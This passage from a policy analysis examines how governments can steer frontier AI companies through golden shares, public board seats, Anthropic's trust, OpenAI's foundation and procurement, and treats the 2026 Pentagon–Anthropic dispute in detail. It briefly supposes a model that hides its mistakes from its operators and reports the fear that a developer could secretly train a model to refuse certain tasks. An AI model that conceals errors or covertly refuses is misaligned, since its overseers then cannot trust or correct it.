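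Suppose the company wants to release its model in three weeks. Under the statutory version, it has to send the safety staff's advice to the agency immediately, and the evaluators have 21 days to test the model. If they find a listed danger, the agency can stop the release and publish its reasons. The company can ask a court to overturn the decision. Voters can read the reasons, and Congress can change the criteria if they prove too strict or too loose.

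This version could fail if the evaluators ran out of time or the danger was new. If the law listed only attacks and weapons, the agency would have to let the release go ahead even if the safety staff had found that the model hid its mistakes from its operators. Congress could let the agency add dangers to the list or extend the deadline once, but this would give the agency more discretion.

Court review would also be one-sided. A company would sue if the agency blocked its release but would not challenge an approval, and members of the public might have no right to do so. The European rulings offer little help because they were about protecting investors from too much government interference. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons for approvals as well, and let someone outside the company challenge those approvals.

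A president with personal discretion over the veto could block the model on the day the safety staff's advice arrived, even if nobody had foreseen the danger. The president could also approve it that day because the chief executive was an ally, or withhold consent until the company changed how its models answered questions about the president. The company could argue in court that such a demand violated its free speech rights, but it would have to prove why the president had refused consent. If the president made the demand by phone and the company gave in, as US Steel did, voters might never hear of it.

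To stop rivals from releasing similar models, the government would need a golden share in every frontier AI company. Applying the same criteria to each would come close to a licensing system. If Congress could agree on those criteria, it could write them into a general law instead, much as Britain came to rely on regulators for water and electricity. A golden share with statutory criteria would be most useful before such a law existed, or in a company that had already agreed to issue the share.

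## Board seats: directors chosen by or for the public

The president's golden share in US Steel carries a seat on the company's board as well as a veto. The seat can be useful earlier than the veto, because a director can hear about budgets and research plans long before anyone sets a release date. Governments have gained seats for public directors by passing laws, buying shares and attaching conditions to deals they approve. Anthropic and OpenAI have also set up their own bodies that choose directors with the public's interests in mind.

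### What one director can do

Delaware law lets directors inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their job, which gives them much more access than shareholders have. A director can also question the chief executive, ask to hear from the safety staff and have a dissent written into the minutes. A board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so one objector can make it meet before it acts.

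A director can have more effect by resigning than by voting. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, federal securities rules require the company to disclose the disagreement within four business days. The company must also publish any letter the director has written about the disagreement. OpenAI has no such duty because its shares do not trade publicly.

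One director cannot stop a decision that the majority supports, and the majority can move sensitive work to a committee that excludes that director. Directors must also keep the company's secrets, so a public director who sees an alarming test result normally cannot show it to a newspaper or a member of Congress. Delaware courts have let some directors share information with the investor who appointed them, when everyone understood that they represented that investor. A government could write similar permission into the terms of its seat, but the board could still withhold some material, such as legal advice about a dispute with the government.

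### Whom a public director serves

Directors owe the same fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders no matter who appointed them, so a director whom a president appoints to represent the public cannot lawfully put the public first unless a statute or the company's charter allows it.

In practice, the duty leaves a cautious director some room, because delaying a risky model can protect the company from lawsuits and lost customers, and courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgment. The duty conflicts more sharply with public safety when the harm would fall on people who cannot sue and a delay would let a rival take the market. A director of an ordinary company who voted for delay anyway, and gave public safety as the only reason, would probably breach the duty.

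Congress or the company can change this. The Sanders bill would do so for the fund's representatives. On safety matters, OpenAI's rules forbid directors to consider profit at all, which goes further than the rules of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

### Government directors at Comsat, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The American government has placed directors on private companies' boards since the nineteenth century. An 1864 law gave it five of the 20 seats on the Union Pacific Railroad's board. The government's directors had a place on every standing committee and had to answer questions from the Interior Department. They did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which the railroad's promoters overpaid a construction company that they owned.

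Congress tried again with the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which set up Comsat, a private company, to run America's part of a global satellite network. The president appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. President Johnson's first choices were the head of General Motors, the leader of the country's main union federation and the president of the University of California.

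The law professor Herman Schwartz examined the arrangement in a sceptical 1965 study, *Governmentally Appointed Directors in a Private Corporation*. The Act set out how the three directors got their seats, but it gave them no separate duties or instructions to report to the president. If their job was to serve the shareholders like the other directors, the president had little reason to choose them. If it was to protect the public, they had three votes out of 15 and no legal protection for putting the public first. Schwartz wrote only a year after Comsat first sold shares, so his study is better evidence about the flaws in the law than about how the directors performed.

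Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders, had public directors for much longer. Before 2008 the president could appoint five of the 18 directors at each company for one-year terms. The law reserved some of these seats for people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, all of which gained when the companies bought more loans. Presidents of both parties also gave seats to political allies.

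In 2003 and 2004, investigators found serious accounting failures at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the presidential appointees on their boards had not prevented. The Bush administration then stopped filling the seats, and Congress abolished them in July 2008. The government took over both companies that September. The seats had been empty during the worst years of risky lending, which weakens the claim, sometimes made by critics, that public directors were to blame for the collapse. The accounting failures are better evidence against them, though directors elected by shareholders missed the same problems.

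All these directors were in the minority. A government with most of the seats could win votes, but it might also change the company's legal status. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, because Congress had created Amtrak by special law to pursue public goals and the government had kept permanent power to appoint most of its board. A privately founded AI company would not fit this test neatly. But if Congress took permanent control of its board, users could argue that the company, like a government agency, may not discriminate against their political views.

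### What worker directors change in Germany

German worker directors provide better statistical evidence on minority seats. Large German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Workers generally elect a third of its members at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. At larger companies they elect half, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, measures the effect of the one-third rule by comparing companies founded shortly before and shortly after a change in the law. Before August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. The change exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees, while most older ones had to keep their worker directors.

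Worker directors had no measurable effect on wages or on labour's share of the company's income. Companies with them owned at least about 40 percent more fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. This contradicts the common prediction that investors will invest less if workers can claim part of the returns.

These results suggest that a minority of public directors would neither ruin an AI company nor change its direction. They do not directly show the effect on safety. Workers and shareholders both gain from investment, which may explain why they agreed on it, but delaying a model usually costs shareholders money. Worker directors at an AI company would know about safety problems earlier than most outsiders, but many would also own its stock, so they might favour a quick release.

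### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic justifies its trust by arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can demand better terms from a company, while the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic therefore created what it calls "a different kind of stockholder". Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, describes five classes of stock.

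| Class | Main holders | What they vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | An entity that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | The other 49.9 percent on those matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
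| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). The co-founders can decide who fills the other three. A majority of the co-founders directs the founders' share, so any four of them can control it (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026).

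Class A shareholders, who could include a government, would decide those three seats only if the founders deadlocked. The founders' share of the vote would then follow the split of the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the entity for 90 days. Class A holders would then choose the three directors, but more slowly than before, because the board would split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

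### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Sitting trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, and none may have a financial stake in it, according to Anthropic (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it easy for the others to drop one who is ineffective, but also one who is stubborn.

By October 2026, the only one of the original five trustees left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other three trustees were former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and one seat was empty. The original group had included Paul Christiano, the founder of a research centre on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but none of the four trustees in October had built a career in that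 field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

### How much power the trust has

Anthropic has called the trust a "check" on how it develops and deploys AI. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence a product mainly by advising the company and choosing directors. The trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

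The trustees also have a right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as a law professor and the company's outside lawyers. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. It must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. One of these is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which analyzes the charter as it stood before the share sale.

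That analysis also found that the trust lacked the board majority it had on paper. A trust-appointed director resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. This left the board with three members from the trust's side and three from the shareholders', and the charter let the chief executive break ties. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling the seat.

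Shareholders can take away the trust's powers without its consent, but Anthropic kept the details private for years. The 2023 design let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust, with the required percentage rising over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic would have had little reason to hide the percentages if the terms were strong, and suggested that an auditor could at least review them. In early October 2026, Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus filed later that month as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

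Anthropic argues that the trust is an experiment and that the company needs a way out if the trustees use their power badly. This is reasonable, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody else can dismiss them. But it makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree, which is probably when an outside check would be most useful. The lawyers say that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court, but mention no such right for the public. The public does get a yearly account of the company's progress, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust.

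### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board later controlled the for-profit business. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but lacked the support of the staff and investors, whose shares were at risk. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026).

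In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the restructuring in court because state attorneys general protect charitable assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose it in return for several commitments.

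The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

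These terms solve the problem of fiduciary duty more fully than Anthropic's do, because Anthropic's directors still have to balance safety against profit. The weakness is that the foundation and the company have largely the same leaders. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and directors who serve on both would have to overrule a decision they had helped to make. The commitments required the foundation to have at least two directors without a company seat within a year, and the committee's chair counts as one of them.

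### Comparing the three sources of authority

| Question | Elected officials appoint directors | Trustees choose directors (Anthropic) | Attorneys general set conditions (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the lever? | The president, often with the Senate | Up to five trustees who choose their successors | Two state officials; the foundation applies the conditions |
| Which decisions does it reach? | Whatever the board decides, if the appointees can win the vote | The choice of most directors, and through them the board's decisions | The choice of all directors; safety rules, including releases |
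| How fast does it act? | At the next board meeting, once the directors are in place | Quickly, if the trustees or their directors know of the problem | The committee can act at once; a lawsuit takes months or years |
| What can the public see? | The appointment, but little of what happens on the board | The trustees' names and a yearly commentary | The main conditions, but not the committee's discussions |
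| How can voters correct its use? | National elections and new laws | Only through new laws | State elections in Delaware and California |

One argument for letting elected officials appoint directors is that voters know whom to blame for a bad appointment. But few voters will choose a president because of one board seat, and the record at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that presidents will treat the seats as rewards. A president could also use a loyal director to find out how a company trains its models to answer political questions.

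No president can dismiss Anthropic's trustees, which is an advantage after *Slaughter*. In a paper that Fortune describes, the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter doubt that such guardians will serve their mission well. They warn that guardians can harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". The ice cream maker has an independent board to protect its social mission, and in 2021 it announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Its owner, Unilever, then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there.

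A trust that blocked an AI model could fail in a similar way if the company's researchers left for a less careful rival. Trustees have good reason to think about how others will respond, but the same risk applies to any body that restrains one company, including a government.

Fried also argues that OpenAI's restructuring leaves the underlying problem unsolved. The attorneys general have an advantage over the trustees because they answer to voters and can go to court. But only about an eighth of Americans live in Delaware and California, and the two offices negotiated the terms in private. Their power also depended on OpenAI's history as a charity and its wish to restructure. They would have no similar power over Anthropic or Google, which began as ordinary businesses.

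### The release case

Suppose the government appointed one of the company's seven directors. That director can read the safety staff's advice, insist on a meeting and argue for a delay, but may lose the vote six to one. At a listed company the director could then resign in protest, and the public would learn of the disagreement about two weeks before the release. But threatening to resign might achieve more than resigning, because the director could not reveal confidential test results in the resignation letter, and the government would have nobody on the board until it filled the seat.

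At Anthropic, the four directors whom the trust appoints could order a delay on their own, and the trust could replace them if they refused. Three weeks would give the founders and employees little time to overrule the trust. If the case for release rested partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's safety policy would also require the trust's own approval. Otherwise, the trustees might depend on directors or managers to tell them about staff objections. A vacant seat could leave the board tied, and if the old tie-breaking rule still applied, the chief executive, who wanted the release, would decide.

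OpenAI's committee has the most direct power, since it can block the model's release without having to show that the model crossed a risk threshold. Its members would still have to oppose executives, and most of them serve on a board with those executives. They would also remember what happened to the directors in 2023. If the committee allowed the release, the attorneys general could investigate whether the directors had considered anything besides the mission, but they would first have to learn that the safety staff had objected. By the time a court ruled, the model would probably have been in use for months.

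## Procurement: influence through what government buys

A government can influence a company that wants its business without holding shares, a veto or a board seat. It can choose which products to buy, set terms, and stop buying from a company that refuses them. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Within a year, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over a dispute about contract terms, which raised the question of how far a government may go in acting against a supplier that rejects its terms.

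### From a need to a contract

A purchase starts when an agency writes down what it needs, such as a tool that summarises intelligence reports on a secure network. These requirements give the agency a lot of influence, because companies design their offers around them. The agency then compares the offers on price, performance and security, and can test the models on its own tasks before choosing.

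The requirements become clauses in the contract. Some require the company, for example, to report security failures or let the agency test each new version. Others limit how the customer may use the product. AI companies normally write these limits in usage policies that most customers accept without discussion, but a customer as large as the Pentagon can try to have them removed.

Once the product is in use, the agency monitors it and can withhold payment if it fails. The government can normally end a federal contract for its own convenience, without proving that the company did anything wrong. If a company has committed fraud or performed very badly, the government can also debar it, which means refusing it new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The company gets notice and a chance to respond, and the government may debar it only to protect itself, not to punish the company.

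Many AI purchases skip some of these steps. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was a "prototype other transaction", a contract type that Congress exempted from most purchasing rules so the military could work quickly with technology companies. Civilian agencies can buy through deals that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates for all of them. Congress's auditor found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Without such records, agencies will struggle to learn which contract clauses work.

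### When a clause changes the product sold to everyone

Most clauses change only what the government receives. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how these models differ from the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and its usage policy permits offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. These differences did not change what other customers could do.

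A procurement clause is more likely to affect all customers when a separate government version would cost too much. A company can cheaply switch off a filter for one customer, but it will seldom train a second frontier model. Requirements about training data or the security of a model's weights therefore tend to affect the commercial product also. The same can happen with physical goods. In the mid-1980s the GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, and Ford soon offered the airbags to ordinary buyers.

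A government can also write contract clauses that apply to a supplier's whole business. A 1965 order by President Johnson barred federal contractors from discriminating against any of their workers, including those who did no work on government contracts. It stayed in force for almost 60 years, until President Trump revoked it by another order in January 2025.

Courts have limited how far such clauses can go. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. Several appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded the law that lets presidents set purchasing policy, because the rule was more about public health than about buying well. A clause on how an AI company treats its other customers could face the same objection unless Congress had approved it.

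### What the government's business is worth

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $47 billion in May 2026. If the Pentagon had spent its whole $200 million in one year, that would have been 0.4 percent of the company's revenue. Spread over the agreement's two years, it was closer to 0.2 percent a year. Losing a contract of this size would not force a frontier company to change its plans.

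Exclusion can cost an AI company far more than its sales to the government, because it can also stop sales to other companies. Suppose a defence contractor spends $50 million a year on Claude, a tenth of it for military work. If the Pentagon bars contractors from using Claude on its contracts, Anthropic loses $5 million a year. If the Pentagon forbids its contractors to deal with Anthropic at all, the contractor has to give up either Claude or its military business, and Anthropic could lose the full $50 million.

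Anthropic told the California court that the measures the government announced in 2026 could cut its revenue that year by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's ceiling. The estimate comes from a company trying to win a lawsuit, but more than 100 businesses did contact Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

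Bargaining power also depends on how easily each side can replace the other. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The government's position was weaker when it wanted something its other suppliers could not match. In April, weeks after the government had called Anthropic a security risk, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

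### Federal purchasing rules for AI

The White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI. If a system has a major effect on people's rights or safety, the agency must test it in advance, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system unless a senior official grants a waiver.

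The other memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires contracts to bar companies from training commercial models on non-public government data without the government's consent. Contracts must also let agencies keep testing the product and switch suppliers without excessive cost. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, which include the uses with the gravest consequences.

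In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". This means the models must give accurate answers, admit uncertainty and not favour partisan views unless a user asks for them. A company that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

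The budget office's guidance of December 2025 softened this in practice. Agencies must at least obtain a company's usage policy, a summary of how it trained and tested the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. They are not supposed to demand the model's weights. But officials still must judge what counts as neutral, and a company unsure of their standards might make its models more cautious about politics for everyone. The order warns against regulating models in the private market, but a company that sells one model to everyone may find it hard to keep the government's requirements from affecting its private customers.

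The 2026 clauses are mostly meant to remove sellers' limits on how the government uses their AI. On January 9 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. In March the GSA proposed a clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose.

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, are voluntary for public bodies. The version for high-risk systems requires suppliers to manage risks, keep technical records and allow human oversight, in line with the EU's AI Act. European buyers who use the clauses are therefore largely writing the Act's requirements into their contracts, whereas American agencies are carrying out presidential policy that the next president can rewrite.

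American agencies could also use the government's own tests of AI models when deciding what to buy. The Wilson Center found no public record of how they use these tests. Although the rules are public, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has ever lost a contract because of a poor safety result.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own terms. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses.

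Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, agreed in a brief supporting the company that current law does not protect people in the United States from AI surveillance. If they are right, a promise to stay within the law leaves much of the danger in place. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

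The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later gave two examples of what worried him. He said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told the department that it did not object to that use, and the court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

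Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government direct private production for national defence.

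Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military and have business ties to Anthropic, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, threatened the company's computing power as well as its sales.

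Michael wrote the four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. One, Section 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

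In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war. The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25.

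| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No, the penalties came before any notice | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Whether Claude was a security risk | Nobody had given a concrete reason to expect sabotage | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design |
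| Result | Against the Section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from defence work |

This disagreement arose partly because the laws differ. Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks by hostile actors, not an open argument over contract terms. The 2018 law's wording gave the Pentagon more latitude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

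The courts also disagreed about how much evidence a prediction of sabotage needs. Michael first claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government stopped pressing that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train the next version to refuse certain tasks.

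That fear has some basis, since AI companies train models to refuse requests and testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government said Anthropic was different because it could no longer trust the company. Lin answered that the distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public statements. The D.C. Circuit traced it to the contract dispute, and the February 24 ultimatum, which was about a contract term, fits that explanation.

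Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's statements point to different threats. The CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what the government may treat as a risk.

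On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in late November. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling against the wider measures still stands.

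### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) must decide how to balance the risks. The argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A commander also cannot wait for a company to approve an exception by phone during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military an essential tool and then keeping control over lawful uses of it.

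Refusing to sell for a particular purpose is different from controlling the military. Anthropic's limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. The argument that elected officials should control the military supports the Pentagon's decision to change suppliers, but it does not justify cutting off a company's sales to firms that have nothing to do with defence.

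This answer depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers. Only a few companies train frontier models. If all of them insisted on the same limits, they would in effect decide what the military could do with the best AI, and power would shift from elected officials to executives. That did not happen in 2026, when OpenAI was ready to sign, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

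"Any lawful use" also gives the executive branch more freedom than the phrase might suggest. Government lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and there is little law on AI surveillance. A limit passed by Congress would have more democratic legitimacy than one written by Hegseth or Amodei, because elected representatives would have voted on it in public. It would also apply whichever company won the contract.

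### Whether purchasing power can punish a company

The dispute shows that a president can seriously damage a company without a new law. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's post, before anyone had written down why the company was dangerous. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but refused to agree to an injunction against his order. Meanwhile, law firms were telling defence contractors to reconsider their ties to the company.

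Lin's ruling puts three limits on this power. The First Amendment protects a company's public arguments about how the government should use its products, even when they are part of a contract negotiation. The Fifth Amendment requires notice and a chance to respond before the government labels a domestic company a security threat and shuts it out, unless there is a real emergency. The government must also follow purchasing law. Section 3252, for example, requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no evidence that Hegseth had.

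The judge rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power at all to order every agency to stop using its products, because the company had not shown which constitutional limit he had crossed. The Pentagon also remains free to choose its suppliers. A later president could therefore try a similar order with a better explanation and a proper hearing.

Officials could also punish a company more quietly, which would be much harder for courts to stop. Much of Anthropic's evidence of retaliation came from posts that called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and accused it of arrogance. If the Pentagon had let the agreement expire and chosen rivals for the next one, Anthropic would have had very little evidence to show a judge.

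### Safeguards

Publishing contract terms would help most when the government pressures a company in private. The public knows about the two disputed limits because Anthropic refused to drop them and then sued. If it had given in during the autumn of 2025, few people outside the negotiations would have known that it had dropped the limits. Agencies could publish the clauses on permitted uses and testing in every AI contract, and keep military details in a secret annex.

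Bid protests are less useful to the public because only actual or likely bidders can file them. A company that believes it lost a contract unfairly can complain to the Government Accountability Office, which normally pauses the award for up to 100 days while the office decides. The office also has little power over "other transaction" agreements like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

Courts can act faster and in public. Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures 27 days after Trump announced them. But the two courts took about six months to issue final rulings, and they reached opposite conclusions on speech and notice. A start-up without billions in revenue might have accepted the government's terms before either court decided.

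Congress has the strongest tools. It can refuse to fund a particular use of AI, or forbid agencies from excluding a company because of its public statements. Section 3252 already requires the secretary to tell congressional committees why milder measures would not work, but this safeguard works only if the committees object to incomplete reports. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left out the explanation, and the judge noted that Congress had not asked for more.

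### The release case

A government agency that already uses the company's models under an ordinary contract can test the new model and refuse to install it. This protects the agency's own systems, but the company can still release the model to everyone else in three weeks. Current clauses would not normally require the company to tell the agency that its own safety staff objected.

An agency could write a stronger clause, such as this invented one:

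> The contractor shall send the agency its safety staff's written advice at least 21 days before offering a new model to any customer. If the contractor releases the model before independent evaluators have reported on that advice, the agency may end this contract.

Rosenbacke and colleagues see contracts as a step between voluntary publication and law, because a contract can give an outsider the power to stop something. This clause gives the agency a warning and a small threat to use against the company. If the new model would raise annual revenue of $47 billion by 5 percent, a month's delay would cost the company about $196 million, nearly as much as the Pentagon could spend with it in two years. The threat would be larger if every agency used the clause. The clause would also be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress had authorised it, since it concerns sales to other customers.

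A threat of exclusion would be much stronger and could come the same day. The defense secretary could phone the chief executive to warn that the company would lose all its defense-related business if it went ahead with the release. But the supply chain laws cover sabotage and manipulation, so a careless release might not fall under them, and the company could sue.

The secretary could just as easily use the threat to get the model sooner. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government used its purchasing power to remove limits on AI. An official who wanted a new model for a military operation might similarly press its developer to ignore its safety staff. If the developer gave in, voters would probably not find out in time to object. Voters could punish the president at the next election, and Congress could change the purchasing laws, but neither would recover model weights the developer had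 already handed over.

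## Public funding and publicly owned AI

Governments also influence AI by funding it. Under conditional funding, a private company gets money, computing power, land or electricity and accepts obligations in return. Under public provision, the state or a public university runs the computing centre or trains the model itself. Conditional funding influences only companies that want what the government offers. Public provision doesn't depend on any company's consent, but it leaves private companies free to build and release what they like.

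### How a conditional grant works

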